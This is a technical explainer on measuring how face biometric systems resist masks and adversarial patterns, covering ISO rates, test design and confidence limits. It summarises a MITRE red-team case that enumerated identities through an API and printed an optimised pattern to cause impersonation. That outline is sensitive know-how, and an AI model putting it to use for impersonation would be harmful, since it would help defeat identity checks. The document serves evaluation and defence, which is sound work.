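Common Criteria evaluators rate the effort a successful attack requires, called "attack potential". For biometric products they can use ISO/IEC 19989, which covers recognition performance in its second part and presentation attack detection (PAD) in its third. The FIDO Alliance lists six factors from BEAT, an earlier scheme of this kind: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, equipment, and access to the target's biometric characteristics. BEAT evaluators score each factor twice, once for working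 out the attack and once for carrying it out.

For a silicone mask, the scores for devising the attack and carrying it out may differ a great deal. Experts might need several weeks to make the first mask, but a person with no special skill could then wear it. This division corresponds roughly to searching for an attack and measuring how often it works. The FIDO Alliance drops it for simplicity when it assigns attacks to its three levels. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the verdict depends on whether an attacker with the specified potential could succeed, so a product can fail because of one cheap, reliable attack even if it resists all others. Repeated presentations still help evaluators judge the potential an attack requires, because one that works once in 200 tries needs far more time and access than one that works half the time.

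### Counting people as well as presentations

Suppose a tester presents masks of 15 people to two products, ten times per mask, and each product accepts ten of the 150 attacks. One accepts all ten presentations of a single person's mask, and the other accepts one presentation for each of ten people. Both have an acceptance rate of 6.7%, but the first leaves one person almost unprotected, while the second exposes many people to a smaller risk.

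*Personal identification* (2024), a working draft from the European standards body CEN, allows for this difference by dividing a test into subjects, trials and attempts. In an attack test, a subject is a combination of a person and an instrument, and a trial is one interaction with the product, which may include several attempts. A trial therefore corresponds to a transaction in the log above. A "setting" describes the circumstances, such as the equipment and lighting.

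The draft has limits at each level. One is the number of successful trials allowed for a single subject, and another is the number of subjects that may reach that limit. Others cap the successes in one setting or in the whole test. With a limit of three successes per subject, the first product above would have one subject over the limit and the second would have none, although a cap on the total would treat them alike. (The limit of three is only an illustration. CEN left the values to separate "application profiles" for particular uses.)

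A laboratory that stops testing as soon as the product reaches a limit saves time but can't report an ordinary success rate. If it stopped after three successes in the first three trials, the rate would be 100%, even if the mask would have succeeded in only 40 of 100. A laboratory that wants a rate as well as a verdict should complete the planned series. The draft's wording was also confusing, because PASS in an attack test meant that the attack had succeeded and the product was vulnerable. Someone skimming a results sheet could easily have thought a column of passes meant the product had resisted the attacks.

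The draft became CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), numbered CEN/TS 18212-3. A final draft went to a vote in December 2025, and CEN ratified it on 13 April 2026. The catalogue entry gives 19 May 2026 as the publication date but still lists the document as "Not Published". The companion part on general requirements appeared in April, according to CEN (2026).

The final draft keeps separate processes for tests, subjects and trials, and draws partly on ISO/IEC 19989-3. It has one fewer evaluation phase than the working draft, so the attack tests have apparently moved from Phase 4 to Phase 3. The part on faces was still only planned. Until it exists, a laboratory can adopt the structure but has no European limits on how many masks may succeed.

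### A red team at a face identification service

A fixed protocol measures how well a product resists a predetermined list of attacks. Members of a red team instead act as attackers and look for any route that works. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes the aim as making the system stronger. One of its own exercises is among the case studies in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

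The team tested a commercial face identification service. After background research, it used a valid account to access the service's programming interface and sent queries to find out which identities the service could recognise. It then collected public data, trained a substitute model, and optimised a pattern against that model, using the averaging over simulated conditions described earlier. When the team printed the pattern and placed it in front of the system, the system made the misidentification the team intended, which is a successful impersonation as the term is used here.

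Neither the FIDO Alliance's test nor Android's would have included this attack, since both use replicas. They also would not have covered the interface that let an account holder discover the enrolled identities, which is a weakness even if nobody prints a pattern. The vendor could limit queries or hide the list of identities without changing the recognition model.

MITRE's record doesn't give the number of presentations, the success rate, the threshold, the number of people involved or the result of a bare-face control. The pattern may have worked every time or only once in many attempts. The vendor also couldn't use the record to check whether a new version of its software is better, because a later team might fail merely by trying different things. To find out, a laboratory would have to repeat the exercise as a measured series, with new prints, a fixed number of transactions and the same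 controls before and after.

Real attackers are not limited to a list of instruments either. MITRE's catalogue also includes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. The identity service ID.me compared each licence with a selfie, for which he wore the same wig. Dozens of the claims succeeded, and he received at least $3.4 million. The weak point was the check on the licence. His face was live and matched the photograph, so even perfect detection of masks and screens would not have stopped him.

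## Outcomes and error rates

MITRE's red team obtained one result, a printed pattern that worked. A measured series produces perhaps several hundred logged responses, which the laboratory has to turn into percentages. The laboratory could truthfully report 12%, 30% or 92.5% from the same 200 presentations of a set of masks, depending on which responses it counts and whether it treats the masks as impersonation or as disguise.

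### What can happen to one presentation

When an operator holds a mask up to the office door, the outcomes form a tree:

- The system gives no response.
- The system responds:
  - It gets no usable sample, for instance because the picture is blurred.
  - It gets a usable sample:
    - PAD flags the sample as an attack.
    - The sample passes PAD:
      - It matches nobody.
      - It matches the target identity.
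      - It matches someone else.

A door system that checks badges compares the face with a single reference, so a match to someone other than the target can occur only in a gallery search. A search may also return both the target and another person, in which case the tester needs to log both names.

Many products don't show testers the result of each step. If a phone shows only "try again", the tester can't tell whether presentation attack detection (PAD) flagged the mask or the face failed to match. ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore distinguishes three levels of evaluation. For a PAD subsystem, the tester sees the PAD decisions. A data capture subsystem combines PAD with quality checks, and the tester sees only whether it produces a usable sample. A full system adds the comparison, and the tester sees whether it grants access.

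### The ISO rates

ISO/IEC define a separate set of rates for each level. Every rate for attacks applies to one species at a time.

| Rate | What it measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of attacks that PAD takes for bona fide | PAD alone |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of bona fide presentations that PAD takes for attacks | PAD alone |
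| APNRR (attack presentation non-response rate) | Share of attacks that get no response | PAD or data capture |
| APAR (attack presentation acquisition rate) | Share of attacks that yield a sample of sufficient quality | Data capture |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Share of impersonation attacks that the system accepts | Full system, verification |
| CAPRR (concealer attack presentation reject rate) | Share of obfuscation attacks that the system rejects | Full system, verification |
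| IAPIR (impostor attack presentation identification rate) | Share of impersonation attacks for which a search returns the target or, in some uses, anybody | Full system, identification |
| CAPNIR (concealer attack presentation non-identification rate) | Share of obfuscation attacks for which a search does not return the attacker or, in some uses, returns nobody | Full system, identification |
| RIAPAR (relative impostor attack presentation accept rate) | IAPAR plus the false reject rate | Full system, verification |

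For *N* attack presentations of one species, and *N*(BF) bona fide presentations, the two PAD rates are:

APCER = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ Res(*i*)

BPCER = (1/*N*(BF)) Σ Res(*i*)

Res(*i*) is 1 if PAD classifies presentation *i* as an attack, and 0 if PAD classifies it as bona fide.

Neither rate is much use alone, since PAD software that flags every face as an attack has an APCER of 0% but a BPCER of 100%. Most PAD software computes a score and compares it with its own threshold, separate from *τ*, so testers often fix one rate and report the other. "BPCER20" is the BPCER when the APCER is 5%, or one in 20. Ngan and colleagues report each rate with the other held at 1%. They suggest limiting BPCER at an automatic border gate, where false alarms take up staff time, and limiting APCER for access to a bank account, where a missed attack matters more. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not permit a report to combine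 the two rates into a single average.

The full-system rates all have the number of attack presentations as the denominator:

IAPAR = accepted impersonation presentations / all impersonation presentations

CAPRR = rejected obfuscation presentations / all obfuscation presentations

IAPIR and CAPNIR have the same form but use search results instead of acceptance or rejection. Older documents use the name IAPMR for IAPAR, with "match" in place of "accept". Busch shows both names in his 2020 talk. "Accept" is clearer because the comparison software can match a mask that PAD has flagged, in which case the system doesn't accept the attack.

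### One log, several percentages

Suppose a laboratory presents silicone masks 200 times, one attempt each, to a door that uses face recognition and checks a badge. Ten presentations get no response. Presentation attack detection (PAD) flags 130 and passes 60, of which 24 match the target. The laboratory then compares the same 60 samples with the wearers' own references, and 15 match.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
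|---|---|---|
| APNRR | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| APCER | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| APAR | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| IAPAR | 24 / 200 | 12% |
| CAPRR | (10 + 130 + 45) / 200 | 92.5% |

The ten non-responses stay in the denominator throughout. For APCER they count as detected attacks, for APAR as presentations without a sample, and for IAPAR and CAPRR as rejections. ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves the evaluator to define a non-response (its example is that no image appears within five seconds) and to state when it counts towards an error rate, so other choices are possible. If the laboratory drops the ten presentations, APCER rises to 31.6% and IAPAR to 12.6%, while CAPRR falls to 92.1%. If it keeps them and counts them as PAD errors, APCER is 35%. CAPRR requires a "reject decision", which, read strictly, excludes non-responses and would make the figure 175 in 200, or 87.5%.

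Counting a non-response as a detected attack favors the product, but Ngan and colleagues also count a failure to process a genuine face as a false alarm in the software's BPCER. A vendor therefore can't improve its overall result just by refusing difficult pictures. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, if a product doesn't respond to a certain material, the laboratory may stop after at least three instruments and record an IAPAR of 0%. That zero rests on far less evidence than 150 refusals, so the report has to give the number of instruments and transactions behind it.

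APAR equals APCER here only because the door withholds each sample until PAD has passed it. If the camera stored the picture first and a server ran PAD later, the camera would have acquired 190 samples, assuming all were good enough. APAR would then be 95%, but APCER would still be 30%.

APCER (30%) is higher than IAPAR (12%) because only 40% of the masks that passed PAD also matched in the face comparison. If the vendor raises the match threshold, IAPAR will fall even though PAD is no better at recognising silicone. A company buying only PAD software should therefore look at APCER, because the company may combine the software with a more lenient comparison.

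### Enrolment and gallery searches

The CAPRR in the example comes from rescoring stored samples against references kept outside the door's database. A live test would have needed two set-ups, because the wearer must be enrolled for an obfuscation test but not for an impersonation test. ISO/IEC 30107-3 prohibits enrolment in the latter in case the system detects the wearer's own features beneath the mask. The rescored CAPRR is only an estimate, since people who wanted to hide might choose a different mask or hold their heads differently.

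IAPIR and CAPNIR do not apply to a door with a badge reader. If the door instead searched a gallery at the same threshold and returned everyone who scored above it, the 24 matches to the target would give an IAPIR of 12%. For a door that opens to anyone in the gallery, the laboratory would also need to count how many of the other 36 samples matched someone other than the target. If six did, the rate would be 30 in 200, or 15%.

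With the wearers now in the gallery, CAPNIR would be 92.5% if it counts every search that fails to return the wearer. If it counts only searches that return nobody, the rate depends on how many of the 24 samples that matched the target were also among the 15 that matched the wearer. Between 24 and 39 samples matched at least one of the two, so the rate is between 80.5% and 88%, or lower if any samples matched only a third person. The laboratory can find the exact figure if it logged both scores for each presentation.

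### Adding the cost to honest users

BPCER and RIAPAR require bona fide presentations. Suppose enrolled employees try the door 100 times with bare faces. PAD flags two of these attempts, and another three pass PAD but do not match. BPCER is 2% and the false reject rate (FRR) is 5%, so:

RIAPAR(*τ*) = IAPAR(*τ*) + FRR(*τ*) = 12% + 5% = 17%.

ISO/IEC added RIAPAR in 2023 because a vendor can reduce IAPAR, the share of attacks accepted, to zero by setting a very strict threshold. RIAPAR adds the share of rightful users rejected to IAPAR. In the standard's illustration, one setting accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of rightful users, for a RIAPAR of 65%. A looser setting accepts 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of users, for a RIAPAR of 42%. In another illustration, with a better-chosen threshold, the two rates are 3% and 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%.

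The sum exposes a threshold that makes a product unusable, but it treats one percentage point of accepted attacks as no worse than one point of inconvenienced users. Few banks would agree with that weighting, and hardly anyone would want a door system that accepts 41% of mask attacks, whatever its RIAPAR rank, so a buyer needs to see IAPAR and FRR separately. The formula in older material also needs checking, because Busch's 2020 slides on the draft revision describe RIAPAR as the ratio of IAPAR to FRR, which would give 2.4 instead of 17% in the example.

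### Rejections that do not help the attacker

The masks passed PAD and kept the wearer's identity hidden in only 45 presentations, or 22.5%. The CAPRR is much higher, at 92.5%, mainly because 130 of the 185 rejections it counts were PAD alarms, which don't help someone trying to get past a guard unnoticed.

The laboratory can get this second figure from the published rates without the log. Every sample that matched the wearer had first passed PAD, so the share that passed and did *not* match is:

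APCER + CAPRR − 1 = 0.30 + 0.925 − 1 = 0.225.

(This holds if both rates include all the presentations and treat non-responses as detected and rejected.)

Suppose the vendor then improves PAD so that it flags 178 of the 200 masks and passes 12, of which three match their wearers. The share of masks that hide the wearer without an alarm falls from 22.5% to 4.5%, but CAPRR rises to 98.5%, which, taken alone, looks like a worse result. A note in ISO/IEC 30107-3 says that concealers want a high APCER as well as a high CAPRR, so a report on obfuscation should give both rates.

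The 22.5% figure also excludes the ten non-responses, because these could lead to a second attempt or a call to staff, which someone hiding their identity would want to avoid. For an unattended camera, the laboratory could include them, which would raise the figure to 27.5%.

### "Attack success rate" in research papers

Research papers on optimised patterns rarely use the ISO rates. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), but there is no common rule for what qualifies as a success, what to count, or which parts of a system to include.

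Leaving out PAD makes the largest difference in the door example. A researcher who ran all 190 samples through the comparison software would probably also find matches among the samples that PAD flagged. If those matched the target as often as the samples that passed PAD, the researcher would count 76 successes in 190 and report an ASR of 40%, compared with the door's IAPAR of 12%. Both figures would be correct, but only the IAPAR measures how often the door opened.

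*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) measures attack success against four near-infrared recognition models. All four identified everyone correctly without an attack, so ordinary recognition errors on the test photographs explain none of the success. But the tests did not include presentation attack detection (PAD), so the success rates apply only to the recognition models. A product built around one of them might stop the attack before the face comparison.

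The unit of counting can matter just as much. *CAAP* (2026), which tests printed patches against palmprint recognition, uses 20 photographs of each of ten people for impersonation. It counts a person as a success if the model returns the target for at least one of the 20. If exactly one photograph worked for each person, the success rate would be 100% by this rule but 5% per photograph. If each photograph instead had an independent 5% chance of working, about 64% of people would count as successes. The rule is reasonable for an attacker who can try 20 times without being locked out, but readers can't compare the result with a rate per attempt.

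Other papers measure success per video frame, as *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* did for the forehead patch. This rate can understate the risk of impersonation, because a door may unlock after only one matching frame.

Papers may also choose their own threshold. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) counts a trial as a success if the cosine similarity to the target exceeds a preset value. The ASR was 54% on the model ResNet50 and 27% on FaceNet. The average similarities point the other way:

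| Model | Similarity to target, no patch | Similarity to target, with patch | Rise | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66% | 77% | 11 points | 54% |
| FaceNet | 18% | 48% | 30 points | 27% |

The patch moved the average score almost three times as far on FaceNet as on ResNet50, but succeeded half as often. The two models score similarity on different scales. Without a patch, randomly chosen people had an average similarity of 68% on ResNet50 and 20% on FaceNet. On FaceNet, the patched faces were still more similar on average to the wearer (69%) than to the target (48%), so a system that returned only the best match would often have identified the wearer.

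An average similarity can't replace a success rate, and a change in similarity is hard to interpret across models. Leonenkova and colleagues tested two online recognition systems by measuring the cosine similarity between pictures of a person with and without the pattern. For the commercial camera, they instead counted how often it returned a wrong identity, so the two sets of results measure different things.

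ASR is adequate for comparing two ways of computing a pattern on the same models, which is the aim of most of these papers. To predict from it how a product will behave, a reader also needs the threshold and its false match rate, the number of people and attempts, and the PAD decision for each presentation. With the individual scores against both the target and the wearer, a reader could recalculate the rates at another threshold.

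### The worst species and the average

A single error rate can mislead if a laboratory pools its results from ten species, as ISO/IEC explain by comparing two systems. The first detects 90% of attacks overall, but it detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species.

The first system has a lower average error rate than the second, 10% against 15%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth species can defeat it every time. Against the second system, an attacker gets past PAD in 15% of attempts with any species. ISO/IEC therefore conclude that the first system is worse in a security analysis.

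For an attacker with a given attack potential, written AP, the standard recommends reporting the highest rate:

APCER(AP) = the maximum APCER among tested species that require no more than AP.

The restriction to AP prevents an expensive mask from determining the result for a product that only has to resist casual attackers. Within that limit, ISO/IEC 30107-3 assumes that attackers use whatever works best. It also argues that the maximum is more reliable because attackers can use species the laboratory never tried. This is a sensible precaution, but an untested species may still be much more effective than the most effective one tested. The maximum also depends on which species the laboratory tests, because adding one can raise it but never lower it. Two products' maximums are therefore comparable only if both were tested against the same species.

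An average can be justified when attackers can't choose freely among the species. According to ISO/IEC, the first system becomes the better one if a guard at the door would stop anyone carrying an instrument of the tenth species. A guard may not stop every such attacker, so suppose that a share *q* of attacks uses the tenth species. The first system then misses a share *q* of all attacks and the second misses 15% whatever *q* is, so the first is better as long as *q* is below 15%. If an attacker picks one of the ten species at random, *q* is 10% and the first system is better.

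Repeated attempts weaken that argument. If an attacker who knows nothing about the systems tries a different species each time, the chance of at least one success after six attempts is 60% against the first system and 62% against the second, assuming attempts on the second are independent. After seven attempts, the chances are 70% and 68%. With enough instruments and no lockout, this attacker will therefore eventually find the weakness that a knowledgeable attacker would have used on the first attempt.

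Averages are also the right tool for estimating losses. Suppose 90% of the attacks on a bank use prints or screens, which PAD misses 2% of the time, and 10% use masks, which it misses 40% of the time. Weighting each rate by its share of attacks gives:

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 40% = 5.8%.

The worst-species rate of 40% would greatly exaggerate how many attacks get past PAD at this bank. But each species' share of attacks is hard to determine. If the bank learns only of the attacks that PAD detects, masks will make up about 6% of its records instead of 10%, because PAD misses so many of them, and the estimate will be 4.4%. The mix will also change if criminals hear that masks work. A simple pooled rate doesn't require such records, but it weights each species by how often the laboratory presented it.

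The FIDO Alliance's two limits for remote identity checks combine both approaches, but public certificates can be less detailed. For example, the entry for iProov's Dynamic Liveness in *FIDO Certified Products* gives only a single IAPAR, 0.00%. In this case no breakdown by species is needed, because the pooled rate can be zero only if the rate for every species is zero.

Even the rate for a single species is an average over its instruments, so it can hide one mask that works every time. ISO/IEC 30107-3 calls such a mask a "golden fake". The standard requires a PAD report to break down its counts by series, test subject and source as well as by species, which would reveal a mask like this.

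## How much a number of presentations can show

Suppose ten people each wear a silicone mask of a different employee and present it 15 times to the face recognition system on an office door. If the door never opens, the laboratory can report an IAPAR of 0% (0 in 150), but the masks might have worked once, or five times, in another 150 presentations. A buyer needs to know the highest true success rate that could still plausibly produce no successes in 150 presentations.

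### No success in 150 presentations

If every presentation succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of no success in *N* presentations is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*).

For 150 presentations, the limit is 1.98%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in 20 would end without a success. Lower rates are compatible with the result. At a true rate of 1%, about 22% of such tests would end without a success.

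The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of 3. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* includes it in an annex on test size. In *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) give the example that 300 independent samples without an error support a claim that the error rate is 1% or less. Supporting a claim of 0.1% or less would take 3,000 error-free samples.

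The 3 applies to a 95% confidence level. The FIDO Alliance uses an 80% level for honest users' error rates, which changes the 3 to 1.61. At that level, the same 150 presentations would give an upper limit of 1.1%, so a limit is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

If some attacks succeed, a tester needs at least 30 successes to be 90% confident that the true success rate is within 30% of the observed one. An attack that works 7% of the time would need about 430 independent presentations to produce 30 successes, and the tester could then say only that the rate is probably between 5% and 9%.

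An upper limit also doesn't give a best estimate of the rate. A Bayesian analysis does, by combining the count with a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believed about the rate beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when the count is zero. With 0 in 150, two common priors of this kind give average rates of 0.66% and 0.33%. The paper therefore recommends using outside information, which for a mask test could be earlier results with similar masks.

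### Ten coins, fifteen tosses each

Repeated presentations of one mask by one wearer are not independent, because the mask has the same flaws every time and the wearer probably holds his head in much the same way. Watson, Johnstone and Driscoll (1987), in *Measuring Verification Device Error Rates*, use the model of "a crate of biased coins", in which each coin has its own chance of landing heads. Someone who takes ten coins from the crate and tosses each 15 times learns a good deal about those ten, but less about the crate than someone who tosses 150 coins once each. Mansfield and Wayman likewise warn that ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000.

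Let *ρ* be the correlation between the outcomes of two presentations by the same wearer. It is 0 if all wearers have the same success rate, and 1 if each wearer either always succeeds or always fails. The statistician Michael Schuckers, in *Distribution-Free Statistical Methods for Biometric Performance Evaluation*, gives the variance of an error rate when each person makes several attempts. With *n* wearers and *m* presentations each, his formula simplifies to:

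variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *nm*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The first bracket is the variance for independent presentations. The second is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. Dividing the number of presentations by the design effect gives the effective number, the number of independent presentations that would be equally informative.

With 15 presentations per wearer and a *ρ* of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 150 presentations are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Putting 29 into the formula for a run without successes raises the upper limit from 2% to about 10%.

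The table gives the upper 95% limit after no success in 150 presentations, for three ways of dividing them.

| *ρ* | 10 wearers, 15 each | 15 wearers, 10 each | 50 wearers, 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 18.1% | 5.8% |

More repeats with the same ten wearers would help very little. The effective number stays below *n*/*ρ*, which is 33 here, however large *m* becomes, so the limit stays above 8.6%. Dividing the presentations unevenly lowers the effective number. If one wearer makes 60 of the 150 presentations and the other nine make ten each, the full version of Schuckers's formula gives an effective number of about 15.

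The 10% figure is somewhat cautious. The design effect corrects the variance, but the chance of seeing no successes also depends on how success rates are spread among wearers. Schuckers models honest users' errors with a beta-binomial distribution, in which individual rates vary smoothly around the average. Atkinson and Schuckers test adjusted confidence intervals on data simulated from the same distribution in *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates*. With this model and a *ρ* of 0.3, I get a limit of about 6% for the ten wearers. But if about a quarter of the masks work in 37% of presentations and the rest never work, *ρ* is also 0.3 and the limit is 9.5%. A laboratory that has seen no successes can't tell which spread applies, so I would use the higher figure.

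### Where to get the correlation

The laboratory cannot estimate *ρ* from the clean run. All ten wearers have an observed rate of zero, which would happen often if *ρ* were 0, and also if *ρ* were 1 and working masks were rare. The usual formula for *ρ* divides the variation between wearers by the total variation. Both are zero here, so the result is undefined.

Bootstrapping doesn't solve this. In a bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws people at random from the test log, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time to see how much it varies. If nobody in the log succeeded, every recalculated rate is 0%, and so is the upper limit of the interval. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, found that bootstrap intervals for the false rejection rate also miss the true rate too often when that rate is close to zero. They recommend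 a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works better near zero, adjusted for dependence in the data.

One safe option is to count people instead of presentations, which amounts to setting *ρ* to 1. The FIDO Alliance does this for honest users. If 25 people make ten transactions each with no false rejections, its rules divide 1.61 by 25, not by 250, which gives 6.4%. In the method that Fogliato and colleagues recommend for false rejections, the effective number also never falls below the number of people. For the ten mask wearers, counting people gives the 26% in the bottom row of the table.

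For attacks, the FIDO Alliance compares the observed count with the maximum allowed and does not require a confidence limit. Ten successes in 150 presentations is a rate of 6.7%, but the upper 95% limit by Wilson's method is about 11% if the presentations are independent. If the 150 come from 15 masks presented ten times each, with a *ρ* of 0.3, the limit rises to about 16%.

Earlier tests in which some attacks succeeded can suggest a more realistic *ρ*. In an extreme example, Cohen and Sharif's defended model was tested on ten images of each of three wearers, and the attacks succeeded in all ten images of one wearer, one image of another and none of the third. A standard estimate of *ρ* from these results is 0.9, which makes the 30 images equivalent to about three independent ones. Three wearers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but 0.3 may well be too low for optimised patterns.

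Data from honest users would suggest a much lower *ρ*. In one of Schuckers's examples, a system wrongly rejected 0.86% of attempts in one group and 2.14% in another, with 312 decisions from 26 people in each group. Resampling by person gave a 95% interval for the difference from −3.8 to +1.7 percentage points, so the data could not show which group had the higher rate. That interval is about 1.5 times as wide as it would be if the decisions were independent, which implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.1. This is only a rough check, because no whole number of errors in 312 gives either published rate. I would not use a *ρ* from honest users for an attack test, because masks can also differ in how well they are made.

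Schuckers also notes that the correlations depend on the threshold. A *ρ* measured at a lenient threshold, where many masks match, may be wrong for a strict one. If the product exports similarity scores, the laboratory can recalculate the outcomes at several lower thresholds and see whether *ρ* rises or falls as the threshold approaches the real one. This works only for the comparison step, because presentation attack detection (PAD) has its own threshold. Without scores or comparable earlier tests, the laboratory should report the limit for several values of *ρ*, chosen before the test so that nobody can pick the most favourable one afterwards.

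### Five tries with one mask

Correlation between presentations weakens the laboratory's evidence, but it also makes repetition less useful to an attacker. At the 7% rate discussed earlier, the chance of at least one success in five tries is about 30% (1 − 0.93^5) if the tries are independent. It falls to about 20% under the beta-binomial model with a *ρ* of 0.3, and to 7% if a few masks always work and the rest never do. Independence is the worst of these cases for the defender, so 30% is a sensible planning figure unless attackers improve with practice.

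The attacker may also bring several masks. If success depends on how well each mask turned out, five masks of the same employee give the attacker a 30% chance, even though presenting the same mask again doesn't help. If success depends on the employee's face, five masks of her are no better than one, and the attacker must choose another target. Systems with the same average success rate can therefore need different defences. Limiting attempts helps a lot when tries are independent, but does almost nothing against the few masks that always work.

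The laboratory can use the log to tell which case applies. Suppose 15 masks have ten presentations each, and ten of the 150 succeed. If all masks were equally good, the successes would be spread over seven or eight masks on average. The laboratory can shuffle the ten successes at random among the 150 presentations many times and count how often they cluster at least as much as they did in the test. One mask would account for four or more of the ten in fewer than 3% of shuffles, so a cluster of that size is good evidence that the masks differ. If the test had only two successes, both would fall on the same mask in 6% of shuffles, so that result would only suggest a difference.

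A cluster doesn't yet show whether the mask or its wearer is responsible. For that, several people have to wear the same masks, as in this invented log of successes in ten presentations:

| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer A | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Wearer B | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Wearer C | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The overall rate is 29%, but mask 2 works 80% of the time whoever wears it, and the other two masks hardly ever work. If the high numbers were all in one wearer's row, the wearer would be the more likely cause. A single high number would be evidence that a particular mask fits a particular face. In Cohen and Sharif's test, each wearer had their own spectacles and their own target, so the results of ten, one and none could be due to the wearer, the spectacles or the target.

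Masks of different employees differ in the face they copy as well as in the quality of manufacture. To separate the two effects, the laboratory needs at least two masks of the same employee.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A laboratory has to divide its time among species, instruments, wearers and repeats. Adding a species takes the most time because each one needs its own series of presentations. According to ISO/IEC 30107-3, the number of presentations needed for a statistically significant test grows in proportion to the number of species.

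A laboratory without the budget for a full series on every species could begin with a short screen. It could test each of 20 species in ten presentations, every one with a different mask and wearer. A species that works 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of having no successes in the screen. One that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance, so the screen usually finds serious weaknesses but misses many moderate ones. The laboratory can then spend the rest of its budget on measuring the species that worked, using new presentations. For a species with no successes in the screen, the report should state that the upper 95% limit on its success rate is still 26%.

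Within a species, ISO/IEC say that the uncertainty depends on how many artefacts and individuals the laboratory tests. Suppose *W* wearers and *I* instruments take part in *N* presentations, with the instruments shared evenly among the wearers. If no instrument suits one wearer better than another, the variance of the measured rate is roughly:

*V*(wearers)/*W* + *V*(instruments)/*I* + *V*(repeats)/*N*.

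Each *V* is the variance from that source. More repeats reduce only the last term. If one operator wears all 15 masks, the laboratory has a reasonable sample of masks but only one wearer, and adding presentations will not correct that.

Repeats are still worth having, because they are much cheaper than new masks. If a new mask with its own wearer costs as much as *C* presentations, the number of repeats that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is:

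*m* = √[*C*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*].

For a mask that costs as much as 40 presentations and a *ρ* of 0.3, the best number is about ten. The table compares three ways to spend a budget equal to 750 presentations:

| Masks | Presentations per mask | Total presentations | Effective number | Upper limit if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 41 | 7% |
| 10 | 35 | 350 | 31 | 9% |

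The third plan has more than twice as many presentations as the second but supports a weaker claim. If *ρ* were 0.9, the best number of repeats would fall to two. A printed photograph might cost only as much as two presentations, and then two repeats would be enough even if *ρ* were 0.3. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary face photographs. Collecting more than 10 to 15 images per person barely improved their estimate of the false rejection rate.

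The formula minimises uncertainty about the average rate. A laboratory that also wants to know whether repeated tries help an attacker should set aside part of the budget for a small block in which several wearers share the same masks, as in the invented log. If three wearers each presented every mask ten times, the block would take 90 presentations but only three masks.

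## Repeatability and reproducibility

Suppose a laboratory presents silicone masks to the office door 150 times and gets in seven times, or about 5% of the time. A second laboratory makes masks by the same recipe, tests the same model of door, and gets in 30 times out of 150, or 20%. If the presentations were independent, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap this wide. The masks, wearers, rooms or doors probably differed in some way, even if both laboratories followed their protocols correctly.

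### Two kinds of agreement

*Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions. For the door, this means the same masks, wearers, camera, lighting and software version, within a short time. *Reproducibility* is agreement between results when the laboratory, operator, equipment or set of instruments changes. Measurement science connects the two with a simple formula:

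*s*(R)² = *s*(r)² + *s*(L)²

Here *s*(r) is the standard deviation of the results when one laboratory repeats the test, and *s*(L) is the standard deviation between the long-run averages of different laboratories. The combined figure, *s*(R), measures how much single results from different laboratories vary.

Chance sets a minimum for *s*(r). If a mask attack has a true success rate of 7%, the rate measured over 150 independent presentations has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, and two repeats can easily differ by five points. Under the FIDO Alliance's limit of ten successes in 150, a product with this true rate would pass about 52% of the time, so two flawless tests of it would give opposite verdicts about half the time.

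Extra presentations reduce only *s*(r). If *s*(L) is 5 points, *s*(R) is 5.4 points with 150 presentations and still 5.0 with 1,500.

Agreement also depends on whether the laboratory compares scores or accept/reject decisions. A mask that scores 0.39 on Monday and 0.41 on Tuesday has a highly repeatable score, but at a threshold of 0.40 the system rejects the wearer on Monday and accepts them on Tuesday.

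### Where the variation comes from

Even a single production run can yield artefacts of varying effectiveness because of the materials, the handling or the surroundings, according to ISO/IEC 30107-3. Printed patterns also depend on the printer. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) photographed a printed colour chart and trained a small network to predict how each colour would come out. They used its predictions when optimising forehead stickers for obfuscation. This lowered three wearers' similarity to their own references from 0.29 to 0.22, 0.38 to 0.32 and 0.19 to 0.16. A second laboratory that prints the same file on another printer may lose some of that gain.

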